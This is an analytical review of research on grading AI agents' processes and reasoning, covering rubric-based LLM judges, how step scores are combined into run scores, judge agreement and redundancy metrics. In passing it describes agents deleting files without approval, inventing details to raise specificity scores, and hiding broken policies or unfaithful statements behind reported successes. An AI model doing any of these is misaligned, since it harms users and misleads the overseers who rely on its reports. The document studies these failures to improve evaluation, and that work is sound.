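For each domain, five human experts wrote rubrics for five representative tasks, 40 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 then distilled these seed rubrics into instructions for writing more. It follows them to write a complete rubric from a new task's wording, attachments and reference solution. Automatic checks confirm that the score levels are in order and that no dimension is missing, and human reviewers revise or reject rubrics they find inadequate. Each rubric has four dimensions, with five score levels per dimension and about two typical behaviours per level, for a total of 12,541 items across the benchmark.

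The published example is a month-end sales reconciliation. The agent gets three files (sales records, bank settlements and invoices) and has to match the transactions, sort them into five categories and report the discrepancies. The judge classes each turn by its stage, such as planning, fetching data, computing or answering, because good work looks different at each one. An agent that has only just opened a file has no result to verify. These are some of the behaviours listed for a computing turn:

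| Dimension | Earns 0.8–1.0 | Earns 0.2–0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | Joins the three files correctly and uses all five categories | Joins them on the wrong columns |
| Efficiency | Joins, classifies and sums in one well-structured script | Runs the same join several times |
| Information use | Uses the exact column names seen in the files | Re-reads files unnecessarily |
| Result verification | Confirms that matches and exceptions add up to the total | Overlooks a visible error, such as mismatched counts |

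Most of the rubric items are hard to argue with, but some are a matter of taste. For example, an agent that reads three files in one call can get full marks for efficiency, while one that reads them one at a time over three turns gets about half. Yet reading one file before opening the next could be prudent if the agent doesn't know what the files contain.

In *AdaRubric*, Ding (2026) tested whether task-specific rubrics beat general ones, which Wu and colleagues did not. Ding had a model write a rubric from each task's description and compared the resulting scores with expert rankings of web-browsing agents. The correlation was 0.51 using generic criteria, 0.65 using a template for the domain and at least 0.72 using a rubric for the task. The generic criteria are a weak baseline because they include qualities such as fluency, which suit chatbots, so the comparison with the domain template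 is more informative.

### The formula on a real run

The judge, again Claude Opus 4.8, receives the task, the rubric and the conversation up to the current turn. It therefore cannot see how the run ends until it grades the last turn, which is a better safeguard than telling a judge to ignore the ending. It gives each dimension a number between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the four:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information use + 0.2 × result verification)

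The process score is the unweighted average of the turn scores. Within each turn, goal alignment multiplies the rest of the score, so a turn spent on the wrong sub-goal scores low even if it is otherwise done well.

The paper includes a full set of scores for one run by Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had to find a university paper about an experiment with a fish bag and calculate the bag's volume.

| Turn | Goal alignment | Efficiency | Information use | Verification | Turn score |
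|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the paper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2. Opens a relevant page, extracts part of what it needs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3. Opens an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 4. Opens the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5. Cross-references other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6. Gives the correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

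The average is 0.662, so the run passes. Without the irrelevant page, the average would have been 0.78. A second irrelevant page with the same score would have lowered it to 0.58, and the run would have failed even though the agent gave the same correct answer.

In the verification column, every turn before the last scores 0.5, which the paper calls the default for those turns. Even turn 5, in which the agent checked its information against other sources, gets 0.5.

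This matters because one of the paper's main findings is that result verification is the "systematic bottleneck" for current agents. The models' median verification scores are between 0.4 and 0.7, about what we would expect if the judge gave most turns the default score. That would also explain why verification scores barely fall on harder tasks and why they correlate least with the other three dimensions. The default can't apply to every turn, since the reconciliation rubric describes good and bad verification for computing turns. But without knowing how often the judge uses the default, we can't tell how much of the bottleneck comes from the agents and how much from the scoring.

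Ding instead has the judge rate how relevant each step is to each dimension, and gives irrelevant steps less weight. The idea is sound, but the published formula multiplies each score by its relevance without dividing by the total relevance. A step that is irrelevant to a dimension therefore lowers the score for that dimension, when it should have no effect.

### What the average hides

Two invented runs show how forgiving the formula is. The arithmetic here is not from the paper.

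An agent that never checks its work but is otherwise perfect would score 0 for verification and 1 for everything else. Each turn, and therefore the whole run, would score 0.80, well above the 0.60 threshold. If the judge instead gives verification the default score of 0.5 on every turn but the last, a ten-turn run would score 0.89. Wu and colleagues gave verification a low weight because many turns have nothing to verify, although they also say that verification at critical turns strongly predicts success.

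Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared drive in nineteen perfect turns, then deletes the originals without asking in the twentieth. If the last turn scores 0, the run averages 0.95. An otherwise perfect twenty-turn run would fall below the threshold only if at least nine turns scored 0. The penalty for a mistake also depends on the length of the run. The same deletion would lower the average of a five-turn run by 0.20 instead of 0.05.

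ClawTrack would catch the deletion, because the unsafe action sets the task score to zero and a pass requires both scores. Wu and colleagues also keep the individual turn scores, where the last turn would stand out. But developers who use only the averaged process score, perhaps because their agent's work leaves no final state to check, could miss a deletion like this.

Wu and colleagues report that discounting early turns or giving final turns more weight did not separate good runs from bad ones any better. Neither change would lower the score much for a single fatal turn unless the weights were extreme. Ding offers two other rules for combining step scores, the geometric mean and the minimum. On Ding's scale of 1 to 5, nineteen steps at 5 and one at 1 have an ordinary mean of 4.80 and a geometric mean of 4.61, so the geometric mean hardly helps. The minimum does help, and Ding recommends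 it when any failed step disqualifies the run, but it would give the fish-bag run 0.066 because the agent opened one useless page.

A better rule would distinguish a wasted step from a fatal one. AgentPex, the system described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), comes close. It takes a weighted average of several evaluators' scores but caps the result at the lowest score from any evaluator marked as critical. If a similar rule were applied to turns, opening a useless page would lower the average slightly, while an unapproved deletion would cap the whole run's score at zero. Someone would have to decide beforehand which failures are critical.

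No single rule for combining step scores into a run score is likely to suit every task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared four such rules on 13 datasets. Its step scores measure how abnormal a model's internal activations are and don't come from a judge, but the problem of combining them is the same. Scoring a run by its worst step was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of the 13 datasets. It worked well for agents, where giving up at a single step often decided the run. In arithmetic, where a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly, averaging the three worst steps worked better.

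### Four judges and one rubric

To check the judge against people, Wu and colleagues had three professionals score 50 turns from 25 tasks. The judge's scores correlated with the professionals' average at r = 0.912, with a kappa of 0.851. The professionals agreed among themselves with a kappa of 0.874, so the judge agreed with them about as well as another professional would have. Fifty turns is a small sample, but the correlation was at least 0.886 on every dimension.

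However, the professionals used the same rubrics as the judge. The result therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.8 applies a ClawTrack rubric much as a careful person would, but not whether the rubric describes good work. The paper also cites 0.874 as the agreement among the experts who wrote the seed rubrics, but the study it refers to measured how consistently people apply finished rubrics.

The team then had four models grade the same trajectories: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.81, and every pair of models correlated above 0.77. Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores are determined by the rubrics rather than by the judges' own preferences.

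That conclusion is plausible. In Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, three leading models graded pieces of writing. When each wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five dimension names and nothing else restored 62% of the total agreement. But agreement produced by a shared rubric isn't evidence that the rubric is right. If marking agents down for opening files one at a time is a mistake, all four of ClawTrack's judges will make it, and their scores will still correlate.

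*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this by having a model clarify the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, then measuring agreement again. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance.

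Agreement between judges can also come from shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven collections that used graded scales. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Because they tended to be wrong on the same items, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost always have been right.

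ClawTrack may suffer less from this than most, because a criterion like "Joins the three files correctly" is very concrete. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people when the criterion was task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. Researchers could test this directly by having experts rank whole runs without seeing the rubric, then comparing those rankings with the process scores.

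Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, which affects whether a run reaches ClawTrack's pass mark. A judge that scored every run 0.1 lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did would fail the fish-bag run. Many runs are probably this close to the pass mark, because 12 of the 20 models on the text tasks have an average process score below 0.60 and the highest average is only 0.670. To show that the benchmark is robust to the choice of judge, the researchers would need to compare the pass rates each judge produces.

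Claude Opus 4.8 has the best average, but it also wrote most of the rubrics and did the judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases in which judges significantly inflated the accuracy of models from their own provider, so this overlap deserves attention, though it doesn't prove bias. GPT-5.5 had the highest process score on the multimodal tasks, 0.617 against 0.602 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other three judges have already graded some of the same trajectories, so publishing each judge's ranking of the models would help considerably in determining whether the judging is biased.

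The judge also scores all four dimensions in one reply. Its prompt includes a warning against the halo effect, but in Nathan and colleagues' test, separate prompts for each criterion did far better than one prompt for all. The correlations between ClawTrack's dimensions range from 0.49 to 0.67. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimensions measure different things, though some of the correlation may come from the judge's general impression of a turn.

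### How closely process scores follow success

Across the trials, process scores and task success correlate at r = 0.466, so a linear relationship between them accounts for about 22% of the variation in task success (r²). The remaining 78% reflects factors the process score doesn't capture and noise in both measures.

The paper also reports that successful trials had higher process scores than failed ones, by an average of 0.945 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large by convention. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a randomly chosen success has a higher process score than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time, and the failure scores higher in the remaining quarter of pairs.

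This is useful for spotting runs that deserve a closer look, but it is a poor substitute for checking the outcome. Similar results may also be possible without an LLM judge. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents with fixed rules that compare the order and content of an agent's actions with those of earlier successful runs on the same task. In 76.6% of pass-fail pairs, the passing run scored higher than the failing one. The method needs several successful runs of each task, whereas a ClawTrack rubric needs only a reference solution.

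The relation is much stronger when scores are averaged over many tasks. The 20 models' average process scores on the text tasks correlate with their average task scores at 0.93 (calculated from the published table), so the process score adds little to the task score when choosing between models. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast in agreement between judges, who ranked 32 models almost identically (0.99) but agreed much less about individual pieces of writing (0.72).

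Task difficulty may account for part of the correlation between process scores and success across individual trials. Process scores fall as tasks get harder, and presumably so do success rates, which would produce a correlation even if process scores were no higher for good attempts than for bad attempts at the same task. A developer choosing between several attempts at a task needs to know whether they are. The ClawTrack data include three trials of every task, so they could be used to check this, but the paper reports only the pooled correlation.

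### A lucky pass and a well-reasoned failure

Wu and colleagues are most interested in the runs where the two scores disagree. In one of their examples, an agent gets a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38. It runs irrelevant searches from turn 5 to turn 12, then finds the answer by chance, which they call a lucky pass. Its goal alignment score stays at 0.3 throughout those turns. They interpret this as aimless repetition, because an agent that was learning from its failed searches would have refined them.

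In the other example, the agent fails with a task score of 0, although its early turns score high for goal alignment and information use. Its verification scores are low throughout, and in the last turn it delivers a result it hasn't checked. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of verification. They may be right, but low verification scores before the last turn could just be the default, so the collapse in the last turn is better evidence.

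The paper doesn't make clear how common lucky passes are. It says that requiring both scores "effectively filters 21.2% of lucky passes", which taken literally would mean that the other 78.8% get through. More likely, 21.2% of the trials that reached the task threshold missed the process threshold, though the figure could also be a share of all trials. The paper never states the base, so the figure isn't safe to quote without that caveat.

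"Lucky" probably covers every success with a process score below 0.60. The fish-bag run would then count as lucky if it had included one more irrelevant page, although that would make it slightly clumsy and hardly a fluke.

Other researchers have drawn the line elsewhere and got very different numbers. Sahoo and colleagues classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding runs as lucky, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. They also sorted the 122 lucky runs by cause:

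| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent kept trying until something worked | 42 |
| The fix was incomplete but the tests did not reveal it | 41 |
| The agent made a quick fix and never checked it | 19 |
| The agent took a valid but unusual route | 15 |
| The agent explored far more than it needed to | 5 |

Only some of these are luck in the ordinary sense. The 41 incomplete fixes are failures that the outcome check missed, and the 15 unusual routes are false alarms. ClawTrack could produce similar false alarms, because the model that writes its rubrics works from one reference solution.

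In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for broken rules and unfaithful statements instead of wasted effort. They found that 27–78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, concealed such violations. Measuring efficiency would not have revealed them, because an agent can break a company's refund policy in very few steps.

An agent should have trouble repeating a lucky pass. One could test this with ClawTrack's repeated trials by splitting the successful runs by process score and counting how often the agent's other two attempts at the same task succeeded. Wu and colleagues say that process scores predict consistency, but they measure consistency as the share of tasks on which all three trials pass. A trial cannot pass with a low process score, so some of that relation follows from the definition.

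### Training on the best-scored runs

The strongest evidence that process scores measure something useful comes from a training experiment. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,400 trajectories by running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on three other benchmarks. They kept the roughly 7,200 trajectories that had the correct outcome and a process score of at least 0.65, then trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on the 5,000 with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same way on 5,000 trajectories drawn at random from all those with the correct outcome.

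They then tested the models on ClawTrack's 229 text tasks. Pass@3 is the number of tasks a model passes in at least one of three trials.

| Model | Training data | Pass@3 | Share of 229 tasks | Task score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | None | 26 | 11% | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| | Random correct runs | 34 | 15% | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| | Best-scored runs | 44 | 19% | 0.410 | 0.372 |
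| Qwen3 30B | None | 44 | 19% | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| | Random correct runs | 57 | 25% | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| | Best-scored runs | 73 | 32% | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3 80B | None | 52 | 23% | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| | Random correct runs | 67 | 29% | 0.551 | 0.407 |
| | Best-scored runs | 86 | 38% | 0.637 | 0.569 |

The Pass@3 figures here must be counts of tasks, although the paper doesn't label them as such and gives Pass@3 as a percentage elsewhere. If the largest Qwen3 model's 86 were a percentage, the model would have beaten the benchmark leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (76.4%), despite a far lower task score. As a count, 86 tasks is 38%, which is close to the 37.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model with almost the same task score. The advantage over random selection, which the paper gives as "+10 to +19 Pass@3", is therefore 10 to 19 tasks, or about 4 to 8 percentage points.

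Pass@3 counts a trial only if its process score reaches 0.60, so it is not a neutral measure for this experiment. Training a model on runs the judge scored highly will probably raise its process scores, whether or not it gets more done. The task score avoids this problem because it excludes the process score. Training on the best-scored runs instead of random correct runs raised the task score from 0.326 to 0.410, from 0.479 to 0.569 and from 0.551 to 0.637. These gains of 0.08 to 0.09 are about twice what the models gained from training on the random runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gains are similar at all three model sizes.

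So selecting runs by process score improved the models' performance on the tasks, not just their scores from the judge, though it is less clear why. The judge tends to score easier tasks higher, and on ClawTrack it scores Claude Opus 4.7 higher than GLM-5.2. The selected runs may therefore have come more often from easy tasks and from the strongest of the three models, and either could have made them better training data. Drawing the random runs from each task and model in the same proportions as the selected runs would separate these effects from the quality of the reasoning.

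The training and test tasks also overlap. One of the three sources is WildClawBench, from which Wu and colleagues adapted some of ClawTrack's tasks. They list 9,012 tasks from it, but the benchmark's own page, *WildClawBench*, lists 60, so the 9,012 must be separate runs, about 150 for each task. Both sets of 5,000 came from the same pool, so the overlap alone does not favour either. But if WildClawBench runs tended to get higher process scores, the models trained on the best-scored runs would have had more practice on tasks like those in the test.

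The grading itself is fairly cheap. Scoring a trajectory takes about 51,000 tokens of input, against 238,000 for the agent's own run.

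## Specificity and redundancy as criteria

ClawTrack's rubrics reward an agent for specificity when it uses the exact column names in a file, and penalise it for redundancy when it runs the same join several times. A judge can score both from the text alone, but the correct score depends on facts outside it. Specific details deserve credit only if they are right, and a step is redundant only if the run would have gone just as well without it.

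### Three reasons to pick up a mug

A sentence of reasoning fails a simple test of specificity if it could accompany many unrelated actions, because it then gives no particular reason for the one the agent chose.

Suppose the mug agent has walked to the counter, and the environment has returned "on the counter there is a kettle, a plate and a mug". The agent's next action is to pick up the mug. It could justify this in at least three ways:

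| Type | Justification | Fits unrelated actions? | Matches the observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "This step will bring me closer to finishing the task." | Yes | Nothing to compare |
| Specific and true | "The mug is on the counter with a kettle and a plate, so I will pick it up there." | No | Yes |
| Specific and false | "The mug is in the sink with a bowl and a spoon, so I will pick it up there." | No | No |

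The generic sentence would fit opening a cupboard or booking a flight equally well, so it should score low. The other two should both score high because they have the same structure, each naming a location and two nearby objects. A judge given only the task and the sentence can't determine which of the two is true. It can only compare their plausibility, which may favour the false one here because the task is to clean a mug and dirty mugs are often in sinks.

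A specificity score rewards made-up details as much as details the agent observed. If a developer tunes an agent to raise the score, the easiest way for it to improve is to mention more objects and places, whether or not it has seen them. Specificity is still useful because it makes claims possible to check, which generic claims usually aren't. A developer could use one judge to find reasoning that is specific enough to check, and a second judge to check it against the agent's observations.

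Invented details do more damage in an agent's reasoning than in a chatbot's answer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, describe "task-state contamination", in which an agent treats an unsupported assumption as a fact and keeps building on it, even when the environment's replies are accurate. This happens because the assumption stays in the history that the agent reads before each later step. For example, an agent that has written that the mug is in the sink might not find it there, then search the cupboard under the sink instead of looking at the counter again.

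Sun and colleagues trained a model to judge an agent's reasoning and proposed action before the agent carries it out. They filtered out training explanations that were not based on the history visible at that point, or that used information revealed only afterwards. A specificity score should be paired with a groundedness check like this one.

### From a chain of thought to a redundancy ratio

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, measure redundancy in chains of thought. Their method turns the text into a graph, finds the shortest route through the graph to a correct answer, and counts the steps that are not on that route. GPT-5 does much of the work:

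1. A program splits the text at line breaks. GPT-5 then merges fragments and divides any step that does two things.
2. GPT-5 labels each step by its function, such as inference, verification, correction, repetition or exploring an alternative.
3. GPT-5 finds every step that states an answer, and the system checks whether that answer is correct.
4. Fixed rules connect the steps with arrows. Each step leads to the next, apart from any that GPT-5 has labelled irrelevant, and shortcuts bypass whatever the rules treat as a detour.
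5. A program lists the routes from the start to a correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads the steps on each route and decides whether the answer follows from them alone. The first route to pass is the "shortest effective path".

The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that are not on this path:

redundancy ratio = (all steps − steps on the path) / all steps

In an invented example, a kitchen has 3 shelves with 4 mugs on each, 5 of the mugs are dirty, and a model is asked how many are clean. It might reason as follows.

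| Step | Text | Function | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 3 shelves of 4 mugs, and 5 mugs are dirty. | Sets out the problem | |
| 2 | 3 × 4 = 14. | Inference | |
| 3 | No, 3 × 4 = 12. | Corrects step 2 | 1 → 3 |
| 4 | Check: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. | Confirms step 3 | 3 → 5 |
| 5 | 12 − 5 = 7, so 7 mugs are clean. | Answer | |
| 6 | Check: 7 + 5 = 12. | Confirms step 5 | 5 → 7 |
| 7 | The answer is 7. | Repeats the answer | |

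The shortest route to the correct answer, 7, is 1 → 3 → 5. The other four of the seven steps (the wrong sum, the two checks and the repeated answer) count as redundant, so the redundancy ratio is (7 − 3) / 7, or 57%.

### What the ratio shows about 21 models

Li and colleagues ran 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average redundancy ratio ranged from 33.3% to 86.5%. The table's last column shows the share of chains that state an answer more than twice.

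| Model | Accuracy | Steps | Steps on the path | Redundancy ratio | More than two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 86.9% | 93.1 | 12.0 | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0% | 63.6% |
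| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5% | 95.5% |

Most models needed a path of only 7 to 13 steps, however much they wrote. Some of the rest was repeated verification, which the paper calls "verification obsession". Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking stood out for going back over answers that were already right. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were less stable. They often switched between right and wrong answers, in both directions, so continuing past the first answer both helped and hurt them.

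The ratio has almost no correlation with accuracy across all 21 models (−0.07, calculated from the published table). Without the six models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the correlation is 0.59, so the more redundant of the other 15 tended to be more accurate. A developer who picked the least redundant of those 15 would get Gemini 3 Pro, which is the least accurate. This doesn't show that redundancy helps, since models that reason at length may be better for other reasons.

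Gemini's low ratio is doubtful because the model used about 390 tokens per step, against about 29 for DeepSeek-R1. The token count covered Gemini's full reasoning, but Li and colleagues could probably collect only a summary of it, in which case the ratio describes the summary.

### How Li and colleagues checked the graphs

To validate the method, the researchers ran it three times on 2,688 chains from three of the models, and the results were 94.2% consistent. They then tested whether the shortest paths preserved the essential reasoning. GPT-5 rewrote each path as smooth text with the final answer hidden, and the model that had produced the original chain read this text and answered again. On average, 95.1% of the answers stayed the same.

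The first result concerns reliability. The second is evidence of validity, but only for the narrow claim that the steps on the path are enough to reach the answer once someone has picked them out. Anyone who reads "3 × 4 = 12, and 5 mugs are dirty" can work out that 7 are clean, but that doesn't show that the model would have written those correct lines without the detours around them. Neither check compares the graphs with ones drawn by people, and the researchers had used the same 2,688 chains to develop the method.

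CoTJudger also covers only reasoning problems that a model answers in one turn. Li and colleagues list interactive tool use and environments with changing states as future work. The difference is large for agents, because an agent that looks at the shelf may get new information from the environment, whereas a model that rechecks a sum gets none.

### Asking a judge about conciseness

A judge can also grade redundancy directly, without a graph. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CALM* when comparing ways to shorten a model's reasoning. Several existing methods interrupt the model at intervals to collect a trial answer, and stop the reasoning when these answers agree or the model seems confident. CALM lets the model continue, but once four trial answers in a row agree, it suppresses the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often introduce another round of doubt.

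The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the resulting chains from 10 to 100 on completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification. The accuracy column below is an average over the paper's four main models, calculated from its results.

| Method | Completeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Justification | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 91.0 | 90.2 | 60.5 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 64.6% |
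| Answer Convergence | 28.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 35.2% |
| Dynasor | 63.2 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 60.0% |
| DEER | 78.5 | 81.3 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.9% |
| PUMA | 85.5 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 63.8% |
| CALM (soft version) | 94.5 | 92.3 | 62.7 | 94.0 | 85.9 | 65.5% |

Answer Convergence, which stops as soon as consecutive trial answers match, is the most concise method and by far the least accurate. It used over 80% fewer tokens than full reasoning and got about half as many questions right. A score based only on conciseness would rank it first and full reasoning last.

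The average score ranks the methods in roughly the same order as accuracy does, because the other three criteria penalise a chain that breaks off early. Conciseness is therefore safer as one of several criteria than as the sole target. But unlike CoTJudger, a conciseness score of 62.7 does not identify which steps were unnecessary.

### Checks that usually find nothing

Penalising redundancy could train agents to skip useful checks. Suppose the mug agent always looks at the shelf after putting the mug down. In 95 runs out of 100 the mug is there, so the check changes nothing and seems redundant to a judge that grades each run separately. In the other 5 the mug has rolled off, and the check allows the agent to pick it up and try again. Without the check, the agent would succeed 95 times instead of 100. ClawTrack's results suggest that verification is already where agents are weakest.

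CoTJudger's rules are harsher still, because they bypass a check even if it catches an error. In a variant of the example, the model writes "3 × 4 = 14", then "Check: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so 14 is wrong", then "There are 12 mugs in total", and then the answer. When a check rejects an earlier step, CoTJudger draws a shortcut from before the error to after the check. The path skips both, so the check counts as redundant, although the model would have answered 9 without it.

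The ratio therefore measures which steps justify the answer, not which steps the model needed to find it. This makes it a poor way to decide which steps an agent can skip, though it is a reasonable way to edit a proof for publication.

Li and colleagues found a steady level of redundancy through the middle of the chains and concluded that it helps keep the reasoning stable. They may be right, but their evidence shows only where the redundant steps occur, not what those steps do.

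### Removing the step to find out

To judge whether a step is redundant, a developer could remove it, run the task many times, and see whether the results get worse. This is a better definition of redundancy than one based on a single run, and Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing it.

One experiment used 633 olympiad questions on which a small DeepSeek model had given the same trial answer four times in a row. Those trial answers were right 46.0% of the time. When the model was free to finish its reasoning, accuracy rose to 56.4%, a net gain of about 66 questions, so the later reasoning helped even though it looked redundant because the answer seemed settled. The true loss from stopping early may be smaller, because each trial answer had to fit into 30 tokens and some answers may have been too long.

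Suppressing the three hesitation words after the same point cut the remaining tokens by about 20% and left accuracy about the same. In the main tests, the stricter version of CALM cut total tokens by 19–25% on the four models, and accuracy rose slightly on each. Some of the later reasoning was therefore dispensable. The test made it possible to separate this reasoning from the corrections, which a rule that treated everything after agreement as redundant would also have discarded.

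Removal tests also have limits. Rare failures take many runs to show up. If dropping the look at the shelf causes 5 failures in 100 runs, a test of 20 runs has a 36% chance of including no such failures, and the look will then seem useless. Redundancy can also hide a check's value. If the agent looks at the shelf twice, removing either look does no harm, and a developer who tests them one at a time might conclude that both can go. For an agent, the developer also has to run the task again without the step rather than just delete it from the log, because later observations may depend on it.

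### Judging an agent's step before it happens

Sun and colleagues' labels for agent steps allow for useful checks. A step is "critical" if it closes an important gap or makes a necessary change, "exploratory" if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible option, and "noisy" if it is repetitive, irrelevant or heading in the wrong direction. Looking in a cupboard that turns out to be empty can count as exploratory, though it would count as waste under a stricter scheme.

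The judge has to choose a label before the action happens. On 3,000 decisions from web research, command-line work and software engineering, the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a macro-F1 of 59.9%. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The model that Sun and colleagues trained for the job reached 70.5%. It did worst on web research (60.9%), presumably because search results are the hardest outcomes to predict.

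The labels have the same weakness as a verdict on a single run. In the training data, a model assigned them after reading a complete, successful trajectory. A precaution that found nothing could look noisy in hindsight, and there were no failed runs to show what can go wrong without one. The trained judge had also learned from labels of this kind, which may explain part of its lead.

Acting on the labels is a more convincing test, because replacing steps based on mostly wrong labels would probably not help. In the EditAct system, the trained model replaces the reasoning and action of any step it labels noisy, and the agent continues from there. Across six benchmarks, EditAct beat the best alternative by 3.2 to 6.7 points on average. The alternatives included generating three candidates and using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to select one.

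However, EditAct replaces steps rather than only removing them, so the gain could come from the quality of the replacements. The gain was largest for the smallest agent, with 4 billion parameters, and smallest for the agent built on the same base model as the judge. This suggests that the weaker agents benefited partly from using a stronger model's decisions.

### What the form of an argument can reveal

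*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) found a strong correlation with accuracy using only the form of the reasoning, even though judging specificity and redundancy seems to require information from outside the text. The method doesn't check facts or use an LLM judge.

A small classifier labels each sentence with the part it plays in the argument. Six of the labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: claim, evidence, warrant (the link from evidence to claim), backing (support for the warrant), qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. A formula then combines two quantities between 0 and 1:

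TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity is the average mark for individual sentences. A plain claim or piece of evidence earns 1, a hedged claim earns 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors progress earns 0. Transition coherence depends on how the sentences follow each other:

transition coherence = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

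Moving from evidence to a claim is good, for example, and moving from one expression of doubt to another is bad.

Consider two mug agents, one that invents a location and one that plans to look. If the classifier labels their sentences as a person probably would, the formula would score the first four times as high as the second. The first writes, "People keep mugs beside the kettle. The mug is beside the kettle." That is backing followed by a claim, which gets full marks for state validity and transition coherence, and a total of 1.0. The second writes, "The mug may be beside the kettle. I should look before I reach for it." The hedged claim gets 0.5 and the monitoring gets 0, so state validity is 0.25. Of the two transitions between their labels, one is neutral and one is bad, so transition coherence and the total are also 0.25.

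### Across models or within them

Kim and Yang tested TRACE on about 26,300 answers from 7 models. TRACE scores had a correlation of 0.741 with accuracy, compared with only −0.147 for the length of the reasoning. They calculated both correlations from each model's averages on each of 39 benchmarks, which gave 273 data points, rather than from individual answers. The 0.741 therefore mixes differences between models with differences between benchmarks.

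Within each model, the correlation across benchmarks is even stronger, between 0.78 and 0.91. Across models it is weaker, about 0.49 when each model's scores are averaged over all the benchmarks (calculated from the published table), and seven models are too few to establish much. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 92%, yet both had a TRACE score of 0.58.

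The correlation mostly shows that a model's reasoning is tidier on the benchmarks where it does well. As with ClawTrack's process scores, difficulty could explain this, since easy questions require less hedging and backtracking. TRACE could therefore be useful for estimating how hard a new set of tasks is for a model, but not for deciding which of two models to trust.

Correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones in all six subject areas, by 0.04 to 0.07. But each area combines easy and hard benchmarks, so difficulty could explain this gap too.

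The 0.741 is also somewhat inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many ways of classifying transitions as good or bad and kept the one whose scores correlated best with benchmark accuracy.

Two of the paper's examples show that well-formed reasoning and correct answers don't always go together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a chemistry question wrong but scored 0.86, because it reasoned neatly from a false premise about how fast oxygen reacts in acid. gpt-oss-20b correctly diagnosed schizophreniform disorder but scored only 0.42. One sentence that lowered its score was "Also could be Schizophrenia if >6 months, but only 6 weeks." The paper treats this as circling in uncertainty, but a doctor would call it ruling out the main alternative, which a measure of good reasoning should reward.

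Kim and Yang also compared TRACE with an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, which picked the better of two models' answers. In mathematics, the judge chose the answer with the higher TRACE score 64.4% of the time. It chose the longer answer only 36.8% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would have matched its choices almost as often.

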